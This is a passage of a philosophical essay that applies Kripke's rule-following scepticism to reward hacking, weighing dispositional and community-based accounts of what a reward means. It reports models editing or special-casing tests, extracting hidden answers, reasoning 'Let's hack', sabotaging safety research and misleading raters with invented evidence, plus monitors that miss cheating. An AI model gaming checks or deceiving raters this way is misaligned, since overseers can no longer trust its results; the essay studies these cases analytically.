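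Developers could let people reply that they have no view, and could repeat questions in different words and to different people. Answers that change between occasions would suggest that people had little settled opinion to report. Stable answers are harder to interpret, because someone who makes up a verdict the first time may remember it the second.

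## When a system hacks its reward, is there a fact about what was intended?

An output is a reward hack if it scores well on the given reward but fails the intended reading. This requires the designers' intention to cover the output, and optimisers often find outputs that the designers never considered. People who object to such an output may be pointing out a mistake in the reward, or they may be deciding for the first time whether the output is acceptable.

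### Error, ignorance and indeterminacy

Suppose an output gets a high score and people object to it. This may be a case of error, where the reward model has learned the wrong reading and the intended one gives the output a low score. It may be a case of ignorance, where the intended reading settles the matter but nobody yet knows how. Or it may be a case of indeterminacy, where nothing the designers meant settles the matter.

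The reward model gives the output a definite score under all three diagnoses, so any indeterminacy is in the standard the developers wanted the score to measure.

In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the model scored outputs that mentioned such creatures above similar outputs that did not. Models trained on this reward picked up the habit, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models. This was clearly a mistake, even without an exact definition of "nerdy".

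Rogero also describes a good example of ignorance. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used a model to audit 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to repair software. The audit classified 63 per cent of the successful repairs as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. If the test is meant to measure problem-solving, a copied solution should not count, but a pass alone doesn't show whether the model copied. People can also be ignorant of the standard itself, for instance if a designer decided how to treat some kind of answer and left without recording the decision.

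Anthropic reported a case that is harder to classify, from a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's customer service agent. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, so the test's expected response was to refuse to change a booking. Instead, the model upgraded the ticket to a better cabin and then changed the flights. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test scored this as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. Anthropic praised the solution as creative but said that, in other contexts, a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking.

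The policy may have left open whether it banned only direct changes or also any other route to the same result. When Anthropic used a policy that explicitly ruled out every route, the model stopped using the loophole. The new wording settles later cases but does not show that the old wording had settled this one.

Records from before the output appeared can help distinguish these diagnoses. If the designers had written down a rule that plainly covers the output, error is the likely explanation. If people disagree at first but converge as they learn more about the output, their disagreement probably came from ignorance. Indeterminacy is more plausible if well-informed people still disagree, the early documents fit both verdicts, and the designers recall having no view. In the airline case, researchers could separately ask the people who wrote the policy whether it allowed an upgrade followed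 by a change, before telling them what the model did.

This evidence would not persuade Kripke's sceptic, because the words in the documents have deviant readings of their own and people's agreement today is one more finite record. The sceptic would say that there is no fact about what OpenAI meant, even in the case of the goblins. The evidence can sort cases into the three groups only if some cases are settled in the first place.

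### Tests that contradict the specification

Researchers can at least construct cases where there is little ordinary doubt about what they want. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks that came with a written specification and tests, which are short programs that check the solution, and altered the tests so that no correct solution could pass. In one task, the specification implied that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test required 3. In another version of the benchmark, they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

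The instructions told models to give the specification priority over the tests, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any pass therefore meant the model had broken the instructions. On realistic software tasks, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the time.

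Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the output needed to pass. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that it would match two different expected answers at once. Zhong and colleagues could classify this trick as cheating without having foreseen it, because they had already decided that the specification took priority over the tests.

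The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92 per cent with loose instructions and 1 per cent with the strictest ones. The loosest version asked models to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible, and did not indicate which mattered more. It is therefore less clear that a model which passed the tests had failed to do what was intended. Part of the drop may have come from stricter instructions removing this ambiguity. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the instructions asked only for the specification and did not mention passing. The models did get feedback about failed tests, however, which may have suggested that passing was important.

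Letting models report the conflict by stopping to ask for human help also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the software tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Even when there is a fact about whether a model did what was intended, it can be hard to discover. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to monitor other models' work, and these monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the self-contained problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software tasks. In one case they missed, the task was to stop relying on outdated names for database settings. An altered test required the outdated setting to take precedence, and Claude Opus 4.1 complied, explaining that this kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented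 an excuse or misunderstood the task. The code contradicts the specification either way, so the uncertainty is about the model's reasons, not about what the designers wanted.

### An argument from recognising hacks

Researchers usually write as if every case were settled like these. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses r* for the "true, unobserved objective", and r̃ for the proxy that developers optimise. It defines the gap between them for a prompt x and an output y:

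Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

The subtraction requires r* to have a value for every prompt and output. Calling r* unobserved allows that we may not know this value, but still assumes that there is a definite one. Analyses based on Goodhart's law usually make the same assumption.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) applies a similar picture to requests made to a deployed system. A user's prompt expresses only part of their intent, and the system can exploit what the prompt leaves out, such as unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted and alternatives they rejected without leaving a record. All of these were in some sense part of the user's thinking. An option the user never thought of is different, because they neither required nor rejected it, and it is not obvious that their intent either permits or excludes it.

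No source sets out in full the argument that seems to lie behind this way of writing, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. An output is a hack only if it fails the intended reading.
2. An output can fail the intended reading only if that reading gives a verdict on it.
3. Some of the outputs that people call hacks are ones that nobody had considered in advance.
4. People are right to call these outputs hacks.
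5. So there is a determinate intended reading, which covers cases nobody had considered.

The first premise follows from the usual definition of a hack, but someone could instead define a hack as an output that developers reject when they see it, which requires no earlier standard. But under that definition, a system could avoid hacking by persuading its developers to approve of what it did.

The second premise prevents people from treating a solution as a failure just because it is surprising. The airline test arguably had this flaw, since it marked an unanticipated solution as wrong whether or not the policy had ruled it out.

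GPT-5's object that equals any piece of text supports the third premise. The designers' instructions covered every departure from the specification, which might suggest that they had considered the trick in a general way. But the sceptic would ask what makes a general instruction apply to this case, just as Kripke's sceptic asks what "count" means when someone explains addition as counting.

If the designers' words don't settle the case, their intentions can't settle it either, because the sceptic questions those too. An intention has content, since some outcomes accord with it and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian's point that the sceptical argument would apply to anything that has content, including thoughts.

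Most people would be least willing to give up the fourth premise. It would be absurd to say that nothing was wrong with code that made incompatible tests pass by making its output compare as equal to everything. Whether this supports the conclusion depends on how far the sceptic goes. The philosopher George Wilson separated two sceptical conclusions in Kripke's book. The basic one is that a speaker's meaning something is not made true by any facts about her of the kind the sceptic asks for. The radical one is that nobody means anything. Kripke called the radical conclusion "insane and intolerable" and tried, on Wittgenstein's behalf, to explain talk about meaning while accepting the basic one.

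Someone who follows Kripke can therefore still call outputs hacks, as long as they have another account of what makes it right to do so. For everyone else, the argument is a reason to believe that some fact about the designers settles whether an output is a hack, although it doesn't identify that fact.

### Does one verdict require a complete reading?

Even if people correctly recognise some hacks, there may be no single reading of the reward that covers every possible output. To judge one output, people only need a standard that is settled for that output. Philosophers make a similar point about vague words. A man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line between bald and not bald, so people can call him bald without settling where the line is.

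In the example of a reward that counts the details in an answer, readings A, B and C all give one point per detail up to 10 details. Beyond that, A keeps adding a point per detail, B gives 20 − x points to an answer with x details, and C stays at 10 points until 15 details and then gives 25 − x. Suppose that facts about the designers rule out A but do not settle whether they intended B or C.

| Details | A (learned) | B | C |
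|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | −80 | −75 |

If the reward model learns A, the optimiser picks 100 details. B and C both rate 100 details far below 10, so choosing 100 is a hack on either reading. But nothing settles whether 12 details are worse than 10. The goblins may have been a similar case. People agree that a goblin in every conversation does not suit a nerdy personality, but it is unclear whether one goblin does.

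The reply therefore succeeds against the argument as stated, since the verdict on one output can be determinate even if the correct reading is not settled for every case. It also suggests that extreme outputs can be easier to judge than moderate ones, because an optimiser that goes far enough may move past the unsettled cases to outputs that are wrong on every remaining reading.

The problem can return when developers try to repair the reward. Suppose they lower the score wherever B and C agree that an answer is worse than one with 10 details, and leave the rest of A unchanged. This rules out every answer with more than 15 details, so the optimiser now picks 15, the last point where B and C disagree about whether the answer is worse. Penalising the cases where B and C agree can remove the obvious hacks, but the optimiser then moves to a case just outside the penalty. Developers could also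 penalise every case where B and C disagree, but they would have to identify those cases and would lose any benefit they offered.

The reply also doesn't avoid the sceptic entirely. It needs some fact that rules out A, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Someone who insists that 68 + 57 is 125 has ruled out quus, even if they leave open what to say about numbers too large to write down. A partial standard requires fewer verdicts than a complete one, but for each verdict on a new case, the sceptic can still ask what fact makes it correct.

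### Do the models know what people wanted?

A model's own reasoning can provide some evidence about whether a case is settled. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported how often models hacked a task under different prompts. Rogero reproduces a table from that report, in which the rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 80 per cent when the prompt also asked the model not to cheat, and 70 per cent when it asked the model not to reward hack. The rate was 95 per cent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

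All the rates METR reported are multiples of 5%, so they could come from as few as 20 attempts per prompt, and the differences between them may be due to chance. Still, mentioning the designer's intentions clearly did not stop the hacking.

A model may hack its reward because it cannot infer what the designer intended, or it may infer this and hack anyway. Rogero quotes reasoning by OpenAI models in training that supports the second explanation. One model looked for the "simplest hack" and ended its reasoning with "Let's hack" before exploiting a weakness in the tests. Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grader preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 increasingly followed the grader's as training progressed.

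But in a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, 72 per cent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, which Thaman takes as a sign that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

When a model calls its own solution a hack, it agrees with the developers about a case that may have been new to both. This is some evidence that the case was already settled, in the ordinary sense, and that the developers aren't making up a rule after the fact. The evidence is not fully independent, because the model learned the word "hack" from human writing. It also doesn't answer the sceptic, who can ask what fixes the meaning of "hack" in the model's reasoning.

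### Changing the request instead of the reward

Developers usually respond to a hack by repairing the reward, but they can also leave the reward alone and change the request so that the hack becomes what they asked for. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe this as modifying "our instructions to align with our oversight". They trained a language model on solutions that passed a visible test but failed on other inputs, and added a request for that kind of code to the training prompts. When they tested the model with the request removed, it hacked less than a model trained on the same solutions without the request. With two of the four prompts they tried, it also wrote correct code more often than before training.

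In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when models learned to hack programming tasks during reinforcement learning, they also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Models that learned the same hacks under a prompt that described hacking as acceptable did not misbehave elsewhere.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They rewarded it for passing altered tests like those in ImpossibleBench. In one of their prompts, they told the model that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained under such prompts still hacked, but they scored about the same on measures of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

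These experiments illustrate why nobody can identify a hack from the output and its score alone. The same code can earn the same reward in both conditions but break the request in only one. Changing the request also affects what the network learns, so the difference is more than a label people attach afterwards.

The wording of a request affects the network's training, but not necessarily in ways that match what people mean by the words. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, a prompt telling the model to "behave as if" a proposed solution was correct worked much better than one telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct, though most people would take the two as nearly the same request.

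Jose and Stastny tried to give the model a favourable view of hacking before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to hack, its average score for wider misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A model's statements about a standard are therefore weak evidence of how it will apply that standard after further training.

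Results on hacking itself also vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models almost always exploited a loophole when the training prompt pointed to it, but almost never did once the prompt was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other work in which the method only partly prevented hacking in reinforcement learning. It also notes that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

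### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators treat hacks can change a measurement enormously. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer.

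| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last is well beyond the range where it considers its tasks reliable, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

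METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids, so the wide range does not show that it had no settled idea of cheating. The three figures treat the same detected attempts differently. Much of the remaining uncertainty is ignorance of facts, such as whether a model that cheated on a long task could have solved it honestly. Further runs with the loopholes closed could help to find out.

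The example also shows that two readings of a measure can give different results when a new kind of behaviour appears. Counting "tasks passed" gives the same time horizon as counting "tasks solved within the rules" for a model that never cheats, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the two horizons differ by a factor of more than 20. METR had already chosen the stricter reading in its standard method. Someone who had only read that one model could "do" tasks twice as long as another might never have had to choose.

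### Meaning as a primitive fact

Some philosophers answer the sceptic that the speaker meant plus, and that this is a basic fact about her which need not be explained by her dispositions, her experiences or anything else. Kripke thought this view might be impossible to refute but found it desperate, because it left the nature of the basic state mysterious. He also saw no explanation of how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many answers. A defender can reply that explanations must end somewhere, and that many people accept other facts, such as moral ones, without reducing them to anything simpler.

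Applied to rewards, the view easily satisfies the presupposition that there is a determinate intended reading. If the designers meant B, then 100 details and 12 details were both mistakes. But the view doesn't help decide between B and C when the designers' documents and reactions fit both. Even if designers know directly what they meant, as speakers often seem to, a designer can be sure that she meant "helpful" without knowing whether a very strange answer counts as helpful.

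Defenders of the view that meaning is a basic fact can accept documents and reactions as evidence of meaning, even though they think it doesn't reduce to them. Engineers already use such evidence, so the view wouldn't change their methods. It also doesn't explain what would change the basic fact. If a system gradually persuaded its designers to talk about helpfulness in a new way, we couldn't tell from the view alone whether they had changed their meaning or made a series of mistakes.

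### Three questions for the other replies

The other replies to the sceptic name something more specific that fixes meaning, such as people's dispositions or a community's agreement. When a system optimises a reward, each reply faces three questions:

1. Does it still single out one reading at the cases the optimiser selects? A reply that condemns 100 details but leaves 12 to 15 open can identify the worst hacks. It does not provide a standard for the cases where a repaired reward will send the optimiser next.
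2. Can anyone use it to correct the reward? The fact has to be one that developers can find out about before the damage is done, and they need some way to separate it from people's errors. People are disposed to make mistakes as well as to judge correctly, for example, so a reply that relies on dispositions needs to distinguish the two.
3. Can the optimiser change the fact that does the fixing? In ImpossibleBench, models could edit the tests. If the tests had fixed what the designers wanted, a model that rewrote a failing test would have changed the standard to fit its code, and the code would then have been correct. The specification prevented this only because the models could not rewrite it. A system that learns from human approval can influence the people who give it, so a reply that relies on their approval must explain why a successful manipulation would still be a mistake.

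## Can people's dispositions fix what the reward means?

A disposition is a fact about what someone would do in given circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. The woman who has never added 68 and 57 would answer 125 if somebody asked her. According to the simplest dispositional reply to the sceptic, such facts make it true that she means addition. The corresponding view of a reward is that it means whatever the designers or raters would approve.

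The view that dispositions fix what the reward means is attractive because raters have judged a finite number of answers but are disposed to judge many more. In the example of the reward that counts details, readings A and B agree on answers with up to ten details. If raters would mark an answer down for its eleventh detail, reading A was wrong before anybody collected a label for such an answer.

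### Finitude, error and normativity

Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she heard them in full, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to match addition for every number she could handle and differ only for longer ones. Rewards have a similar problem, because a language model can write a program too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Raters might approve such a program at a glance, but they have no disposition to judge all of it.

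His next objection is that this view can't account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is adding badly, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a different function, for which 28 is correct. The same problem arises for ordinary words. The philosopher Paul Boghossian pointed out in 1989 that someone who would call a cow "horse" on a dark night would, on this view, mean "horse or cow" by "horse".

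Kripke also objected that a disposition is only a fact about what someone will do, whereas meaning addition settles what she should answer. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, doubts that this refutes dispositionalism. A utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in promoting happiness without thinking that "good" means "promotes happiness", and a dispositionalist can treat meaning the same way. Boghossian prefers the related objection that meaning addition can't be the woman's disposition to answer 125, because it explains that disposition and nothing can explain itself. Similarly, raters seem disposed to approve an answer because they find it helpful, which would explain nothing if being helpful were the same as being disposed to win their approval.

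### Blackburn's extended dispositions

In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) replied to the objection from finitude with the example of a brittle glass, which would break if it struck a rock on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, the woman has procedures for adding, and the answer she would accept for an enormous sum is the one she would reach by repeating them often enough.

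Blackburn dealt with mistakes by including people's dispositions to withdraw answers as well as to give them, so the answers that count are those they would keep after investigation. If Smith would change his answer from 28 to 38 after counting two heaps of 19, he means addition. A deviant rule might also affect someone's behaviour before it requires them to do anything different. Blackburn imagined a bricklayer who is told to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and takes this to mean two at a time up to 1,000 and then four. The bricklayer may react oddly to the instruction straight away, perhaps because he can't carry four bricks. Designers who meant reading A might likewise reveal it by planning for very long answers.

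In 1989, Boghossian also found the objection from finitude unconvincing, though he warned that not every idealisation is legitimate. The fact that a much larger and faster tortoise would overtake a hare does not show that an ordinary tortoise can. By 2015 he sided with Kripke, arguing that the glass could reach Alpha Centauri unchanged, but a person who could take in any number, however large, would no longer be a finite biological being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that the objection is that nobody has these extended dispositions, not that we don't know what they are.

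Even Blackburn thought that dispositions could provide only a standard for choosing between functions, not an account of what it is to be faithful to a rule. He also noted that a calculator built to add, but with faulty hardware, could be physically identical to one built to compute the faulty function. The standard for calling one of them broken has to come from outside the machine. Similarly, a reward model that learned reading A by mistake could have exactly the same parameters as one deliberately trained to follow A. The raters' dispositions are outside the reward model, but they also contain mistakes.

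### Warren's normal situations

*Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (Warren 2018) defends a more careful version of the dispositional view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the woman means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as exhaustion or a drug, is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she answers more questions. She can therefore make occasional mistakes and still mean addition.

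This definition handles random slips better than systematic ones. Smith forgets to carry even when he is sober and rested. In 45 per cent of randomly chosen two-digit sums, the last digits add up to ten or more, so at least that share of his answers will be wrong however many he gives. By Warren's test, Smith does not mean addition. A dispositionalist could accept this result or, as Blackburn did, appeal to Smith's willingness to correct himself.

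The encyclopedia also raises a more general objection. Suppose someone satisfies Warren's definition and answers 125 to 68 + 57. The sceptic can say she means quus and makes a mistake every time. To rule this out, normal situations would have to be ones in which she answers with the sum and her words require the sum. It is hard to see how to guarantee this without adding that she means addition, which dispositions were supposed to explain.

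A dispositionalist may answer that this begs the question. On their theory, to mean addition is to have the disposition, so nobody could have the disposition and mean quus. But they still have to explain why these dispositions fix meaning when others, such as Smith's, may only produce errors.

### Can anyone say what good conditions are?

Warren's normal situations are one attempt to pick out the dispositions that count. More generally, a dispositionalist can say that a word applies to whatever people would apply it to under good conditions. Boghossian requires that these conditions rule out mistakes, and that the theorist describe them without referring to meaning or the content of people's beliefs, which the theory is meant to explain.

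He gives two reasons for thinking that no conditions satisfy both. One, from 2015, is that good conditions depend on who is judging. People do arithmetic best in a quiet room after a good night's sleep, but some other creature might do it best in a noisy room without sleep, and that creature could still mean addition.

The other reason, from 1989, is that almost any belief can lead to a mistake when combined with suitable others. Someone might see a currawong, an Australian bird, in perfect light and call it a magpie because she thinks magpies are the only birds in the area. She might also be wrong about what magpies look like, or trust an authority who has misidentified the bird. The list of beliefs that could mislead her is endless. To exclude them all, the theorist would need to specify in non-semantic terms what makes a state a belief with a particular content, and anyone who could do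 that would already have a theory of meaning.

The same difficulty arises with raters. A rater who is calm, honest and in no hurry will still approve a dangerous medical answer if she has a false belief about the drug involved. Developers can tell her the facts about that drug, but they can't list in advance every false belief that might matter.

However, developers don't need a reduction of all meaning. They can use words such as "true" and "believes" when they describe how raters should work. The circularity objection matters to them only if they must use the intended reading of the reward to decide which judgements count.

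### Selecting the answers that raters get wrong

Systematic mistakes matter more when an optimiser targets approval. Suppose a system writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are right. A rater approves 90 of the right answers and rejects 98 per cent of the wrong ones. She misjudges only about 2 per cent of the answers, but she approves 198 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the answers she approves are wrong. If the task is harder and only 10 answers are right, that figure rises to 96 per cent.

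This is selection from a fixed set of answers, but training can also make the misleading ones more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

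The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on judgments from people who assessed answers and arguments without a time limit, and the other on general preferences from a public website. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how raters checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
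|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first pair of figures covers only the tasks that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which tasks they failed. After the model's training, raters approved more outputs, although the share of correct ones barely rose. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full 3 minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less.

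The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people could not read properly in the 3 minutes the raters had, so the experiment provides little evidence about careful readers. Three to five other people had set the correct answer to each question after reading without a time limit. On the questions, the experiment therefore compared some people's hurried dispositions with other people's unhurried ones. A dispositionalist can say that the unhurried dispositions always determined what the reward meant.

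Later research on reward models suggests that time pressure is not the only problem. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found that a language model trained with reasoning graders could mislead their strongest judge, which did not have the human evaluators' three-minute limit. But that judge was also a language model, so the result doesn't show how far an optimiser could mislead people who had plenty of time.

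### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has described an extreme case, in which people choose a future by inspecting descriptions of possible worlds and picking the one that looks best. A hostile AI could design a world that looks wonderful on inspection but is terrible in ways nobody would notice. Armstrong calls this a siren world. A search through every possible world for the most attractive one could also find a siren world, even if nobody had designed it.

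A reader objected that a world that looks very good isn't necessarily less likely to be good than one that looks fairly good. One reply is that the danger depends on how many worlds the search covers. Suppose that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren world. A random sample of 10^110 worlds would contain about 10^10 acceptable worlds and almost certainly no siren worlds. A search through all the worlds would include the siren worlds, and would choose one if it looked better than everything else. These proportions are only illustrative, and the argument for a limited search fails if siren worlds are more common than acceptable ones.

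On the simple dispositional view, a siren world is not a mistake, because people would approve it and so it is what they wanted. Blackburn's version does better, because people who investigated the world or lived in it might withdraw their approval. But a world could be designed so that investigation never reveals the problem, or so that its inhabitants come to like it. The dispositionalist then has to say whether to count people's reactions before they enter the world or after it has changed them.

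### Can developers exclude hurried and manipulated judgements?

Developers can exclude hurried judgements in advance by setting a minimum time. They can do this without knowing what outputs a system will produce, although they may not know how much time is enough. In the first row of the table, the judgements behind the reward were already unhurried, but training on them still made wrong answers more convincing to raters in a hurry. Giving people more time to label the data therefore doesn't protect those who judge the optimised outputs under time pressure.

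Manipulation is harder to exclude. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model supported wrong answers with invented evidence and with selectively chosen real passages. Developers could ban invented quotations in advance, since a simple program can compare a quotation with the source. Such a program can't detect selective quotation, because somebody has to judge which omitted passages matter to the question. In programming tasks, one problem was code that was hard to read. A limit on complexity would exclude some of it, along with correct programs that need to be complicated.

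A list of banned methods covers only those that developers have thought of, and the optimiser can still find others that win approval. A general definition would cover them all. Developers could say that an output manipulates raters if it gains their approval in a way unrelated to its quality. But "quality" here refers to the intended reading, so this definition can't help to fix what that reading is. It may still help people recognise manipulation when they already agree about quality.

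Some exclusions fall between these two. For example, developers could count only the approval that remains after an independent critic has pointed out every factual error in the output. This rule relies on the idea of truth but not on the intended reading of the reward, and developers can adopt it before they know what the errors will be. It would exclude an answer that depends on invented evidence, but not one that flatters raters without saying anything false, unless developers also decide that flattery should not count. Some people may want an encouraging tone, so that decision is partly about what the reward should mean.

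### What remains of the reply

Raters are disposed to approve or reject many of the unfamiliar outputs that the optimiser selects. If they would reject an answer with 100 details, that is a reason to count reading A as wrong. Their dispositions may not settle how to judge an answer with 12 details, if they would approve or reject it depending on which other answers they had just seen. Dispositions also don't settle how to judge the whole of an output that nobody could read, and if an output manipulates raters into approving it, their actual approval is mistaken.

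Developers can find out about many dispositions before they deploy a system. They can show the same optimised outputs to one group of raters under ordinary conditions and to another with more time, expert help and access to the sources. Where the groups disagree, developers have evidence of a mistake and can use it to correct the reward. This works only as long as the second group's conditions lead to better judgements, and developers need some independent reason to think they do, such as an answer key or a program they can run.

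A system can also change people's dispositions. If the reward means whatever raters would approve next year, a system that alters their tastes in the meantime can make its own outputs correct. Developers could avoid this by defining the reward by the dispositions people had on a particular date, before the system could influence them. They would then have to estimate how those people would have judged outputs that did not yet exist. Choosing a date would also leave in place the mistakes people were already disposed to make. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training changed only the models, but the raters still accepted more wrong answers.

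## Can a community's agreement fix what the reward means?

A person's dispositions include her mistakes, and nothing in the dispositions separates the mistakes from the correct answers. Other people can help separate them. When Smith forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, a teacher can correct him. Similarly, a second rater can reject an answer that the first approved too quickly. Kripke found an answer to the sceptic in Wittgenstein, and this kind of checking is central to it.

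### Kripke's sceptical solution

Most replies to the sceptic try to name a fact that makes it true that a woman means addition. Kripke called these straight solutions and offered a "sceptical solution" instead. It concedes there is no such fact and asks when people are entitled to say she means addition and what use they have for saying it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kripke's conditions for saying that someone means addition by "plus". Her answers must agree with the community's often enough, especially on simple sums, and her wrong answers must not be bizarre. If she answers 115 to 68 + 57, others can see that she forgot to carry, but if she answers 5, they can't recognise any attempt at adding. Saying that she means addition is useful because it tells people they can rely on her answers. For example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as other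 people do. If her answers later become strange, people can decide that she no longer means addition, even if she once did.

Kripke thought that nobody could apply these conditions to a person considered in isolation. If she is inclined to answer 125, we have only her inclination to go by, so no one can say that she should have answered 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this argument, attributing meaning to someone's words depends on a community whose members respond uniformly, so there can be no private language.

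Developers treat reward models in much the same way. They say that a reward model has learned helpfulness if it agrees with people on enough held-out comparisons and its errors look ordinary. On Kripke's account they are entitled to say this only provisionally. If the developers mean reading B and the reward model has learned reading A, it passes every check on answers with up to ten details. By the time somebody checks a longer answer, an optimiser may already be producing answers with 100 details.

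Critics doubt that the solution can work without the facts about meaning it gives up. People's past uses of the sentence "she means addition" fit deviant rules as well as the ordinary one, so something has to determine which rule governs it. Wright (1984) raised the related doubt that if under the solution no sentence states a fact, the sceptic's own conclusion doesn't state one either. Kripke had conceded that someone might understand even "agreement" in a quus-like way, but replied that the same is true of any description in any language.

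In 1989, Boghossian questioned whether the conditions for crediting someone with addition really involve a community. Someone who knows he is drunk will not require another person's answers to match his own before he credits her with addition. He wants to know whether she gives the correct sum, and his own answers are evidence of that only when he adds reliably. Similarly, developers who discover that their raters were in a hurry stop treating every disagreement with the raters as a fault in the reward model.

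### What if everyone makes the same mistake?

Other philosophers turned agreement into a straight solution, on which the correct use of a word is whatever use the community agrees on. Wright had worked out a detailed version in 1980, though he later seems to have given it up. On this view, an individual can be wrong by departing from the community, but "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet".

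The first objection is that communities are finite too, so the sceptic can set the threshold for quus above any number that anyone has added. A community can still check more than one person can. A hundred programmers can divide up a program that none of them could read alone, although nobody may then have judged how the parts work together.

Shared error is a more serious problem for rewards. Blackburn and other critics pointed out that a whole community could go wrong without any collusion. Boghossian returned to his example of the cow that looks like a horse on a dark night. If it fools one person, it will probably fool 17,000 people like him. If communal agreement determines meaning, "horse" means "horse or cow". A communitarian could count only judgements made in good light, but that requires an account of good conditions, and anyone with such an account could apply it directly to one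 person's judgements.

The communitarian can answer that agreement is meant to replace our ordinary idea of truth with the best substitute left after the sceptic's argument, not to match it. For rewards, this has the uncomfortable consequence that an output which deceives everybody would be a success.

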